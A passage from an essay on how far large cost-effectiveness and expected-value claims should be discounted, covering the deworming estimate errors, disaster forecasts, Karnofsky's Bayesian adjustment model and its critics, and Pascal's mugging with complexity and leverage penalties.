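A large mistake can also push a claim to the top of a ranking. In 2006 a major report on global health, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, estimated that treating children for common intestinal worms cost $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) saved, or roughly a year of healthy life. The figure made deworming the second most cost-effective treatment in the report, and journal articles, campaigners and charity evaluators repeated it. GiveWell later obtained the underlying spreadsheet and found five errors, which it described in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011). Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43, nearly a hundred times as much.

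Almost all of the supposed benefit came from curing one symptom, a cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of this impairment as having it, although only about 1 in 20 did. It also applied a figure meant for a million children to a group of about 209,000, which inflated the number of cases another fivefold. Two entries in an official table of disability weights had also been swapped, so the symptom appeared about 19 times as severe as it should have.

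In the original spreadsheet, about 22 per cent of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had the impairment. With 110 million children in that age group and the severity the spreadsheet used, they would have lost 11.2 million years of healthy life to roundworm each year. The official estimate for all the harm roundworm did to them was 31,000 years. This gap revealed the problem, and GiveWell believes any specialist who had examined the calculation independently would have noticed it.

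GiveWell thought the corrected figure of $326.43 was too pessimistic, partly because it left out long-term benefits, and put the likely cost at $30 to $80. If GiveWell was right, the original estimate was about 9 to 23 times too low and the corrected one was about 4 to 11 times too high. The Happier Lives Institute, another charity evaluator, later criticised GiveWell's own model in *Deworming and decay*. GiveWell had assumed that the economic benefits last 40 years without declining, which conflicted with data from the main study it relied on.

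GiveWell chose to investigate the figure partly because it looked too good, so we can't tell from this one case how often such figures are wrong. Some enormous benefits are real. In comments on GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Carl Shulman, who writes about existential risk, noted that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Shulman also cited smallpox vaccination and Norman Borlaug's work on the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution. It would have been a bad mistake to dismiss those projects because their promised benefits were too large.

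### Forecasts of catastrophe

Warnings about disasters have a reputation for exaggeration, partly because of the British forecasts for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD). vCJD is a fatal brain disease that people caught by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. In 2000, epidemiologists said that it could eventually kill anywhere from a few score people to 136,000 (Ingham, 2003). Roy Anderson, the epidemiologist behind the forecast, gave the lower end as 63, and later told Prospect that nobody had known how infectious the beef was or how long the disease took to appear. By February 2025, the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) had counted 178 deaths in Britain and knew of no living patients.

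The top of the range, 136,000 deaths, was over 760 times the actual toll. But the range contained the outcome, and the forecasters had been open about how little they knew. People who remembered only the top figure mistook it for a prediction that had failed.

Better data soon narrowed the range. *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, published by researchers at Imperial College London in 2003, gave a best estimate of 40 further deaths, with a range of 9 to 540. Including data from appendix samples raised the estimate to 100, with a range of 10 to 2,600. At about that time, Times Higher Education reported 129 cases, with seven patients still alive. About 56 of the eventual 178 deaths were therefore still to come, close to the lower estimate of 40.

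In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported ones, if nothing more was done to stop the outbreak. The whole West African epidemic, which also struck Guinea, had about 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths.

Experts have also underestimated large effects. The designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons. It reached 15 megatons because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing to the reaction, contributed a great deal. The fallout poisoned people on inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

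The operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible, but managers doubted the result and asked for more study instead of raising the defences. The tsunami of March 2011 came close to that estimate, reaching 14 to 15 metres at the plant. It flooded the emergency generators and led to three meltdowns.

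On 8 April 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington forecast about 60,000 American deaths from Covid-19 by 4 August, with a range of roughly 31,000 to 127,000. More than 150,000 had died by then, so the institute's range, unlike that of the vCJD forecasters in 2000, was too narrow to include the actual toll.

### Why such forecasts are hard to score

The Ebola projection described what would happen without further action, but governments and aid workers built treatment centres, traced contacts and made burials safer. The projected number of cases was about 19 times the number that occurred, and this gap combines any exaggeration with the effect of the response. The projection was too high by a factor of about two if the response cut cases tenfold, and by a factor of almost ten if the response halved them.

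Precautions may also have made warnings about vCJD look exaggerated. In 2004, tests on 13,000 appendix and tonsil samples suggested that thousands of people might be carrying the disease without knowing it. Four people also caught it from blood transfusions. In *New findings allay fears over large-scale epidemic of vCJD* (2007), the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine reported that the future toll was likely to be far lower than first expected because precautions had greatly reduced the infections that blood could spread. To judge a warning fairly, one would need to know what happened in a similar place that took no precautions, or to ask forecasters beforehand what they expected if people did act.

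A false alarm doesn't always mean that the forecaster made a mistake. Suppose experts issue ten separate warnings, each giving a 1 in 10 chance that 100,000 people will die. If they are right about the odds, about nine of the disasters will never happen. Someone who takes those nine as proof of exaggeration and ignores the next such warning would be ignoring an expected 10,000 deaths.

Lists of famous failures are also a poor guide to how often forecasts fail, because people choose examples that support their view. Critics of alarmism pick disasters that never came, while those who worry about complacency pick ones that nobody prepared for. Accurate forecasts of ordinary problems rarely make either list. Finding a base rate would require collecting all the forecasts of a given kind before anyone knew the outcomes, including their probabilities and conditions, and then counting how many were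 too high or too low. Even a complete record could never include a confirmed prediction of human extinction, because nobody would survive to confirm it.

### From factors of ten to 10<sup>20</sup>

The measured exaggerations are small compared with astronomical stakes. Estimates of very large medical effects shrank by a factor of about three or four, estimates of the effects of nudges by about six, and estimates of the benefit of deworming by between nine and a hundred, depending on which correction one accepts. On Bostrom's figures, even a tiny chance of securing the future was worth 10<sup>22</sup> lives in expectation. Dividing that by a hundred still leaves 10<sup>20</sup>, more than ten billion times the world's present population.

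A defender of discounting could reply that larger claims are exaggerated by larger factors, but the available measurements can't settle whether they are. Suppose that treatments said to be 10 times better than the usual one typically turn out to be about 3 times better. The truth could be a third of what people claim or the square root of it, since the square root of 10 is also about 3. For a claim of 10<sup>20</sup> lives, the first rule leaves about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> and the second leaves 10<sup>10</sup>, not much more than the number of people alive today. These results differ by a factor of about three billion, even though both rules fit the evidence on treatments.

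The former GiveWell analyst at Coverage Critic, drawing on an essay by John D. Cook, warns against extending any rule far beyond the range where it was observed. If a drug's effect rises in a straight line between 10 and 100 milligrams, nobody would expect it to keep rising that way up to a kilogram. The warning applies equally to people who multiply assumptions together to reach 10<sup>20</sup> lives and to people who would dismiss such estimates by extending a pattern from medical trials.

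Nudge trials and deworming estimates concern what interventions achieve, so they give good reason to doubt a donor or researcher who claims to know how much a particular act would reduce the risk of extinction. Cutting such an estimate tenfold or even a hundredfold would be consistent with past errors, and could easily change which of two similar projects looks better. But these studies provide almost no evidence about how many people could live in the future.

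## How much should an estimate shrink as the claim grows?

Two rules, dividing every claim by the same factor and taking each claim's square root, both fit the evidence on medical treatments but give enormously different answers for a claim of 10<sup>20</sup> lives. Choosing between such rules requires a model of how much the options really vary and how estimates of them go wrong. The best-known model appeared in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was arguing against donors who multiply rough guesses together and give to whichever charity has the highest product. He thought the impressive estimates need a much larger correction than most people make, even if such estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

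Karnofsky begins with the beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate, which treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97, while a beer with a hundred of them scores 4.88. The ten imaginary reviews act as a prior, so a beer needs many real reviews to score far from the average.

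### Karnofsky's model

Charities have no review count, so Karnofsky judges an estimate by the size of its likely error. The prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A value of 0 is the good that an average use of the money would do, and a use with a value of 1 is in the top 16 per cent. Someone then estimates a particular charity's value as X. The errors in such estimates also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s.

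Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. Bayes' rule gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/s²:

adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X ÷ (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 shrinks to 8 if its error is 0.5, to 5 if its error is 1, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10.

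Karnofsky then considers estimates so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X. He represents this by setting the error, s, equal to X, which makes the adjusted value X ÷ (X² + 1). The second column of the table shows the result, and the other two columns show what happens if the error grows more slowly or stays the same.

| Estimate (X) | Adjusted value, error equal to X | Adjusted value, error equal to √X | Adjusted value, error always 1 |
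|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 50 |

When the error equals the estimate X, a claim of 100 counts for only a tenth as much as a claim of 10, because a wider error makes an estimate less informative. An estimate of 1, with an error of 1, is 1.65 times as likely to come from a charity whose true value is 1 as from an average charity. For an estimate of 100, with an error of 100, that ratio is only 1.01, so there is almost no reason to move from the prior.

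Some people cautiously assume a 99.99 per cent chance that an estimate is worthless, which reduces an estimate of X to X ÷ 10,000. Karnofsky objects that this isn't nearly cautious enough for the largest claims. At X = 100, his formula and the 99.99 per cent rule both give about 0.01. At X = 1,000,000, the rule gives 100, while his formula gives about 0.000001. On his model, a mugger who threatens one person deserves more attention than one who threatens a hundred, and one who threatens 3↑↑↑3 people deserves practically none.

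### Does the error grow with the claim?

The larger claim ends up with the lower adjusted estimate only because its error is assumed to be larger too. Karnofsky defends this assumption for back-of-the-envelope estimates. If the error equals the estimate, there is always a 16 per cent chance, judging by the estimate alone, that the right figure is zero or less. He sees no obvious reason for that chance to change when a rough estimate rises from 5 standard deviations to 500. He also says that if he had calculated that mosquito nets save a life for a hundredth of a cent, he would have immediately suspected a mistake.

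Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity-recommending group Giving What We Can, accepted that errors grow but doubted that they grow so fast. In a comment on GiveWell's follow-up post, he suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. Halving the error only raises the adjusted value's peak from 0.5 to 1, and the value still falls after that. With the square root, the adjusted value becomes X ÷ (1 + X), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky's result, that the adjusted value eventually falls as the claim grows, therefore requires the error to grow faster than the square root of the claim. Nobody in the exchange had data on how the errors in charity estimates grow, though one could collect some by comparing old estimates with later, better ones.

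Another commenter, Ron Noble, found it absurd that a charity is more likely to be terrible the better it looks. Taken alone, an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 does imply about a 2 per cent chance that the true value is below −100. Karnofsky replied that this result comes from the bell curve and disappears if one measures value on a logarithmic scale.

Further evidence can raise the adjusted value of a large claim even on Karnofsky's assumptions. If K independent estimates all equal X, each with an error of X, the error of their average is X divided by the square root of K. The adjusted value is then KX ÷ (K + X²). Its maximum is half the square root of K, so four estimates can raise it to 1 and a hundred to 5. GiveWell took this as a reason to examine a charity from many angles instead of refining one calculation. But K calculations usually share data and simplifications, so they count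 as far fewer than K independent estimates.

### Measuring in factors of ten

A plain bell curve describes poorly how much good charities do. In comments on the same post, Carl Shulman pointed out that it gives a charity a chance of one in tens of thousands of being more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, and one in hundreds of billions of being more than 7 above. Under this prior, vaccination in poor countries and the eradication of smallpox would be practically impossible. Someone who held it could not believe in them even in hindsight, because fraud or collective error would always seem a more likely explanation of the evidence. Karnofsky agreed that nobody should hold such a prior about lives saved, and instead defended a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve.

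On a logarithmic scale, spread and error both become factors. Suppose that charities typically differ from the middle one by a factor of ten, and that estimates are also typically wrong by a factor of ten. Each standard deviation is then one order of magnitude. If someone estimates that a charity is N times as good as the middle one, the prior and the estimate get equal weight, and the adjusted figure lies halfway between them in orders of magnitude:

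adjusted value = N<sup>1/2</sup>

Under this square-root rule, a claim of 100 shrinks to 10, a claim of 10,000 to 100, and a claim of 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of a hundred, the estimate gets a fifth of the weight, so the exponent drops to 1/5 and a claim of 10<sup>20</sup> shrinks to 10,000. A larger claim still counts for more than a smaller one, however large the error, as long as the error is the same for both.

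These adjusted figures are medians, so the true value is as likely to be above them as below. The expected value is higher, because a true value ten times the median raises the average far more than a true value one-tenth of the median lowers it. In the example with equal weights, the expected value is about 3.8 times the median, so a claim of 10,000 has an expected value of about 380. The gap is large when errors span many orders of magnitude.

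Karnofsky's result returns in a weaker form if the error also grows on the logarithmic scale, so that a claim of 10<sup>3</sup> is typically wrong by three orders of magnitude and a claim of 10<sup>20</sup> by twenty. With the same prior, a charity's expected value is about 14 times the median charity's before anyone makes an estimate. It peaks at about 22 times the median after a claim of a few hundred to a thousand, and falls back to about 16 times after a claim of 10<sup>20</sup>. An enormous rough claim is then nearly worthless as evidence, though it still raises the expected value slightly.

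### Which tail is heavier?

Ord thought that even a log-normal prior gives too little probability to successes on the scale of smallpox eradication. The alternative is a heavy-tailed prior, and statisticians have studied how such a prior affects a surprising estimate. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) continues work that Bruno de Finetti began in 1961 and that Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 gave a formal theory.

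Suppose that the prior is centred on 0, the estimate is 10, and each has a standard deviation of 1. If both are normal distributions, the adjusted value is 5, which is strange because it is five standard deviations from both the prior's centre and the estimate. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) describes how heavy tails avoid this compromise by letting one source of information override the other.

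When the prior and the estimate conflict, the adjusted value stays closer to the one with the thinner tail. If the prior is a Cauchy curve, which is roughly bell-shaped but falls off far more slowly than a normal curve, the adjusted value rises to about 9.8. This prior allows for the occasional extraordinary charity, so a reliable estimate can reveal one. If the Cauchy curve describes the errors instead, the adjusted value drops to about 0.2. Such estimates are sometimes wildly wrong, so the listener concludes that this one is and disregards it.

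*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) describes a test from baseball. In 1970, the batter Roberto Clemente got hits in 40 per cent of his first 45 attempts, while the average among 18 players was 26.5 per cent. The usual method, which uses bell curves throughout, moved every player's estimate the same proportion of the way towards the average. It predicted 29 per cent for Clemente over the rest of the season, but he achieved 34.6 per cent. A prior with heavier tails moves the estimates for players near the average about as much as the usual method does, but moves the estimate for an outlier like Clemente less.

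The method that did badly for Clemente worked much better for the three batters just behind him, whose averages fell from 37.8, 35.6 and 33.3 per cent to 29.8, 27.6 and 22.2. A heavy-tailed prior improves the forecasts only if some players really are as exceptional as Clemente.

In arguments about enormous stakes, true values and errors probably both have heavy tails. A few projects have done extraordinary good, and a published estimate from the deworming spreadsheet was wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred. How much an estimate should shrink depends on whether true values or errors of the claimed size are more common. A stranger can easily invent any number, so the errors in muggers' claims have a far heavier tail than strangers' actual powers do, and Pascal can disregard the claim. Astronomers who count large asteroids work from observations that other astronomers can repeat, so their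 errors probably have a much thinner tail, and a surprising count from them should change people's minds.

### The power rule

Karnofsky came to think that the crucial question was whether the prior chance of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. A simple formula shows why. Suppose that a listener's credence in a claim about N lives falls in proportion to N<sup>−a</sup>, and that the listener values every life equally. Leaving out a constant:

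expected value = N × N<sup>−a</sup> = N<sup>1−a</sup>

The exponent a measures how steeply belief falls as the claim grows. Bigger claims have a higher expected value if a is below 1, the same one if a is exactly 1, and a lower one if a is above 1.

| Exponent (a) | Fall in credence for each tenfold rise in N | Expected value after a tenfold rise in N | Expected value after a 10<sup>20</sup>-fold rise in N |
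|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 29% | 7 times as high | 10<sup>17</sup> times as high |
| 0.5 | 68% | 3 times as high | 10<sup>10</sup> times as high |
| 1 | 90% | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 97% | a third as high | 10<sup>10</sup> times lower |

With an exponent of 1, a listener offers the same sum whatever the number. This is complete scope insensitivity, and it matches the equal median offers in the bird survey. The mean offers rose by a tenth, which would fit an exponent of about 0.98. The fall in belief in the Lofoten survey corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.15.

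The two reasons for doubting a large number combine in this formula. Suppose that the prior falls as N<sup>−0.5</sup>, because few people can affect many others, and that the likelihood ratio also falls as N<sup>−0.5</sup>, because exaggerators favour large numbers. As long as the resulting credence is small, it falls roughly as N<sup>−1</sup>, though neither reason alone would make it fall that fast.

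A log-normal prior has no single exponent, because its tail gets steeper further from the median. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the exponent passes 1 at about 200 times the median, and outcomes larger than that contribute less and less to the expected value. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, this point moves to about 1.6 billion times the median. Few people could say confidently which spread is closer to the truth, yet the choice determines whether a claim about a billion lives is worth taking seriously.

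The exponent also has to hold over the whole range. When the claim grows 10<sup>20</sup>-fold, a difference of 0.05 in the exponent changes the result by a factor of ten, and a difference of 0.5 changes it by a factor of 10<sup>10</sup>. No survey or set of medical trials could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.05, so for claims of astronomical stakes the exponent must come mainly from an argument about how the world is arranged. One such argument is that few people can be in a position to affect vast numbers of others, which would put a at 1.

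### Does the adjustment defeat the case for preventing extinction?

Charities that try to prevent human extinction have the most to lose from a steep discount. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) defended them against Karnofsky's model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of extinction from advanced AI, paid for the essay and so had a stake in its conclusion.

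Kaas accepts the basic idea and illustrates it with a simple example. Before any analysis, a donor thinks there is a 49.99 per cent chance that a proposed invention is worthless, a 50 per cent chance that it is worth 1, and a 0.01 per cent chance that it is worth 100. Its expected value is therefore 0.51. An analyst then reports that the value is 100. The analyst gets the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so this report is four times as likely if the value is 100 as if it isn't. The report raises the expected value only to 0.54.

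But the estimate shrinks in this example only because the big prize is rare. If the prize were 10,000 and just as probable as before, the same report would raise the expected value to 4.5, nearly all of it from the prize. To keep a large claim from dominating, the prior has to fall as the prize grows. Kaas argues that for extinction the prior would have to fall absurdly far.

Asteroids are the clearest case. On Kaas's round figures, an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a hundred million years, or a 1 in a million chance per century. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million to establish that no such impact is imminent. If the world has ten billion people, preventing a century of this risk saves an expected 10,000 lives, at $10,000 each, along with a millionth of humanity's future. Charities working in poor countries save a life for about $1,000, so they are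 ten times as cost-effective if only people now alive count.

The ranking changes if future people are counted. Each $10,000 spent on asteroids also preserved, in expectation, about one part in 10<sup>10</sup> of humanity's future. If ten quadrillion people could still come to exist, the figure used in the mugger's calculation about a habitable Earth, that is worth a million lives, against ten for the same money spent on aid. Aid would rank first again only if the asteroid estimate were discounted by a factor of more than 100,000. The estimate does overstate the value of surveys, because it assumes the survey removed the whole risk, and later surveys will find less. But correcting for both would reduce it by a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred, and the frequency of impacts, on which it also depends, isn't a guess.

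A fairly steep prior may not be enough to reverse such a ranking. Kaas supposes that the chance of saving at least X lives per million dollars falls as X<sup>−1.5</sup>, starting from a minimum of 10 lives. The chance of reaching 1,000 lives, a plausible figure for the best aid charities, is then 1 in 1,000, and the chance of reaching 100,000 is 1 in a million. The higher figure is a thousand times less likely but a hundred times better, so the evidence for it has to be only ten times stronger than the evidence for the aid charity to make up the difference. Most of any million charities are also easy to rule out, since donkey sanctuaries, opera houses and the like aren't trying to save lives.

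Kaas offers a thought experiment for people who think their prior is steeper than that. A coin always lands heads if humanity has an astronomical future that we can protect, and is otherwise fair, so each head doubles the odds of such a future. On Karnofsky's bell-curve prior, a true value of 10 starts out about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> times less probable than an average value, so it would take 72 heads in a row to make the two equally probable. A value of 100 would take more than 7,200. Anyone who would change their mind after a few dozen heads doesn't hold such a prior.

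The essay also warns against correcting the same estimate twice. Suppose an analyst starts with a raw figure of 10, applies the prior with an error of 1, and publishes the adjusted value of 5. A reader who mistakes the 5 for a raw figure and applies the same prior again will get 2.5. Even an analyst who only dropped the assumptions that looked too good to be true has already done part of the reader's discounting. People who routinely divide every published estimate by ten therefore risk correcting twice, though the deworming figure shows that some published estimates haven't been corrected at all in this way.

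### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied in the comments on Kaas's essay that he had never believed priors rule out charities of this kind. He was objecting to arguments that rely on the size of the stakes and barely address whether the charity can affect them. A strong case for a charity's likely impact could overcome the prior. He thought he and Kaas agreed that the possibility of a vast benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one.

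He also denied that a low prior makes a claim impossible to believe. If someone generates a random number between 1 and 10<sup>100</sup> and reports it, that number had a prior of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, yet listeners rightly believe the report at once. The report is very strong evidence because someone misreporting the number would have no reason to choose that particular one. The same reasoning doesn't support the mugger, who has every reason to name a huge number whether or not he can deliver.

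Karnofsky's most important reply was that Kaas had applied the prior to the wrong quantity. He meant it to describe how good an action is compared with other actions, not how many lives it saves. Ordinary good deeds have indirect effects too. A child saved by a mosquito net may help others, who help others in turn, and this chain has some small chance of influencing the whole future. If so, a vast future raises the value of nearly everything, and preventing extinction need not be astronomically better than distributing nets.

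The philosopher Nick Beckstead made a similar point against Shulman's "Charity Doomsday Argument". Shulman had reasoned that if humanity has a vast future, then asteroid tracking did immense good. A thin-tailed prior rules out any charity doing that much good, so anyone who holds one would have to conclude, from opinions about charities alone, that humanity is doomed to extinction or a cramped existence. Beckstead answered that the argument fails if other actions also shape the future, because asteroid tracking then no longer has to do so much more good than they do.

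Kaas had tried to estimate one of these indirect effects. Saving lives promotes growth, and growth might bring forward the date when humanity settles other galaxies. In a model by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, each year of delay puts about one galaxy in 6.3 billion permanently out of reach. If a poor country of 100 million people changes the date by a month, each person changes it by about 25 milliseconds. Spending $1,000 to save one life would then secure about one part in 10<sup>19</sup> of the future, while $1,000 spent on asteroids secured about one part in 10<sup>11</sup>.

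On these very loose figures, asteroid tracking did about 75 million times as much for the future as aid does. That ratio is the same whether the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> people or 10<sup>52</sup>, because a larger future multiplies the value of both kinds of spending equally. Karnofsky's reply therefore caps the advantage, which no fixed discount could do, though the cap is still far above any exaggeration found in medicine or charity evaluation. Aid might also make extinction more or less likely, by making societies more stable or by speeding up dangerous technologies. Neither writer had a way to measure these effects, which could easily outweigh a few milliseconds.

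### When the probability itself is a guess

Karnofsky's model concerns errors in estimates of value. People also misjudge probabilities, especially minute ones, and Pascal may have been wrong to think that the mugger had a 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> chance of being honest. *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue to address this kind of error. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that muggers now seek out people like him, and urges him to decide in advance how to respond, allowing for his own likely mistakes.

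They begin with a simple case in which half of all muggers have a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of being honest, given the evidence of their appearance, and half have a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random, so whatever he guesses, the chance that the mugger is honest averages about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. The mugger always offers enough happy days to give Pascal an apparent profit of 50 per cent. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> days. These are really worth only 0.75 days in expectation, less than his wallet is worth, so Pascal should keep it. If he guesses the lower probability, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> days, which are worth about 7,500, so Pascal should plan to trust the mugger who looks less honest.

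The fuller model uses log odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. For tiny probabilities this is practically the exponent, so 10<sup>−16</sup> becomes −16. Pascal's prior for the true figure is a bell curve centred on −16 with a standard deviation of 2, so he is about 95 per cent confident that the probability lies between 10<sup>−20</sup> and 10<sup>−12</sup>. His errors in judging a particular mugger have a standard deviation of 3. He is as likely to be a thousand times too high as a thousand times too low, but high errors raise the average more than low errors reduce it. For example, the average of 10<sup>−16</sup>, 10<sup>−15</sup> and 10<sup>−14</sup> is 3.7 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, nearly four times the middle figure.

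Suppose Pascal estimates a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> that a mugger will deliver what he promises. Russell reports that Pascal should divide this estimate by 225. An offer whose expected return first appeared to be 100 times the wallet's value is then worth less than half the wallet, so Pascal should refuse it. If the return appeared to be 1,000 times the wallet's value, the offer is still worth more than four wallets, and he should accept.

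The factor of 225 doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. Weighting the prior and the estimate by one over their variances gives a median of about 10<sup>−14.8</sup>, which is nearly a 600th of Pascal's estimate. The average is higher than the median, as it was for charities on a logarithmic scale. The remaining variance is 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/9), or 2.77, which makes the average about 1,500 times the median. Mistakenly using 0.36, the inverse of that variance, gives the published factor. With the correct figure, Pascal should raise his estimate from 10<sup>−12</sup> to about 2.6 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, and accept even the 100-fold return.

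The pattern Russell describes does appear at a higher estimate. If Pascal puts the probability at 10<sup>−8</sup>, he should divide it by about 224, refuse a 100-fold return and accept a 1,000-fold one. Whether he should lower or raise an estimate depends on how it compares with the average probability he expected beforehand. A few relatively trustworthy muggers raise that average to about 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, far above the median of 10<sup>−16</sup>.

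Estimates below that average should go up. Russell has Pascal raise an estimate of 10<sup>−20</sup> by a factor of about 1,500; with the corrected variance, the factor is about 900,000. As with the mugger who looked less honest in the simple case, a surprisingly low estimate is probably an underestimate. Pascal resolves to turn away muggers who seem especially honest and pay those who seem especially shady, a plan that Arnauld admits does not completely reassure him.

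Arnauld hopes the lesson will help future donors choose between nets that prevent fevers and speculative machines that might help far more people. These donors may well overestimate small chances of success, and if so, they should lower their estimates. But a discount for misjudged probabilities depends on the estimated probability, not on the size of the prize. The mugger can outweigh any finite discount Pascal chooses by promising a larger prize.

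## How improbable is it that one person could affect so many?

To resist a mugger who can name any number N, Pascal needs a credence that falls at least as fast as 1/N, which means an exponent of at least 1 in the power rule. Two penalties on the prior might make it fall this fast. A complexity penalty makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest full description is. A leverage penalty reduces the probability that someone can affect N others by a factor proportional to N.

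### Why a complexity penalty is not enough

The usual complexity penalty halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that this is strict by everyday standards, since a 20-bit hypothesis starts at 1 in 1,048,576. Evidence can still overcome such odds easily, as it did for Karnofsky's randomly generated number.

The penalty does stop a mugger whose promise is not too large. Suppose a stranger says that our world is a computer simulation, that he helps to run it, and that for five dollars he will save a googol lives (10<sup>100</sup>). Since 2<sup>332</sup> is about 10<sup>100</sup>, the penalty cancels the promised lives if his story takes at least 332 bits to write out in full. It almost certainly does, because a full description has to cover the physics of his universe and the state of mind that led him to make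 the offer. The story seems short because ordinary language leaves out these details. Similarly, "Thor" is a shorter explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, but a program that simulated Thor's mind would be much longer than one that solved the equations.

If the stranger offers a googolplex lives instead (a 1 followed by a googol zeros), the penalty is too small to offset them. To cancel that number, his story would have to be about 3.3 × 10<sup>100</sup> bits long, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But a googolplex is easy to describe, because a very short program can compute it. If naming it adds 50 bits to the story, the probability falls by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, while the number of lives rises from a googol to a googolplex. Much smaller numbers don't cause this problem. Yudkowsky would readily put the chance that a random stranger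 runs the simulation below 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>, which is enough to offset the 10<sup>18</sup> happy days in Bostrom's dialogue.

The same difficulty arises without a mugger, because an action's expected value includes every hypothesis. Suppose there is one hypothesis of each length, and the one with n bits has probability 2<sup>−n</sup>. If no outcome is worth more than 100, the products of value and probability soon become negligible, and their total approaches a finite limit. If the values grow as 3<sup>n</sup>, each product is one and a half times the one before, and the total grows without limit.

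De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general version of this result. The agent in the proof considers every environment that a computer program could describe and that fits what the agent has seen so far. It gives each one a positive probability, never below a floor set by some computable formula. As n rises, the largest number that any of the first n programs produces exceeds any given computable formula infinitely often. Each record-setting program can be used to build a hypothesis that matches all past observations and then delivers an outcome at least that valuable. Because the floor is computable, infinitely many of these hypotheses are valuable enough to contribute at least 1 each to the expected-utility sum, so the sum never converges.

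So an agent of this kind with computable values can calculate expected values only if there is a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. More experience doesn't help, because the troublesome hypotheses agree with everything the agent has observed. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the result to agents that act repeatedly, and listed several ways to avoid the problem. The simplest is to limit value. An agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, have values that no program can compute, or care about something other than its own perceptions. De Blanc thought the paper's most questionable assumption was that value depends only on perceptions, since this resembles assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves.

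### Hanson's counting argument

Robin Hanson's suggestion starts from the fact that few people can each control the fates of many. In a population of a million, where each person's fate is controlled by one member of the population, at most 1,000 people can control 1,000 fates each, and at most one person can control them all. Someone chosen at random therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of controlling 1,000 fates, and at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of controlling a million. In general, the chance of controlling X fates is at most 1/X, however many people there are.

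Yudkowsky then loosens the assumptions, since up to ten people might share responsibility for a decision, and up to ten such decisions might largely settle how someone's life goes. At most 100 people can then be responsible for any one person's fate, which raises the limit from 1/X to 100/X. The difference is trivial when X is as large as 3↑↑↑3. In both cases the exponent in the power rule is exactly 1, which follows from counting and doesn't depend on how often people lie or exaggerate.

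The penalty applies to being in a special position and doesn't limit how big the universe can be. One can accept it and still believe that 3↑↑↑3 people exist, but believing that they all depend on oneself requires extraordinary evidence. Similarly, it is easy to believe that a lottery sold ten million tickets and that somebody won, but much harder to believe that one's own ticket won. A bystander who overhears the mugger should be nearly as doubtful as Pascal, because very few people are ever within earshot of someone with power over so many lives.

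A penalty on large universes would be much harder to defend. In his 2007 post on the mugging, Yudkowsky considered making hypotheses less probable if they need a lot of computing time or memory. This would justify dismissing the mugger's claim, but it would also favour the idea that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory to simulate. It would be a bad prior if it led astronomers to doubt that the galaxies are real, because they have excellent evidence for them.

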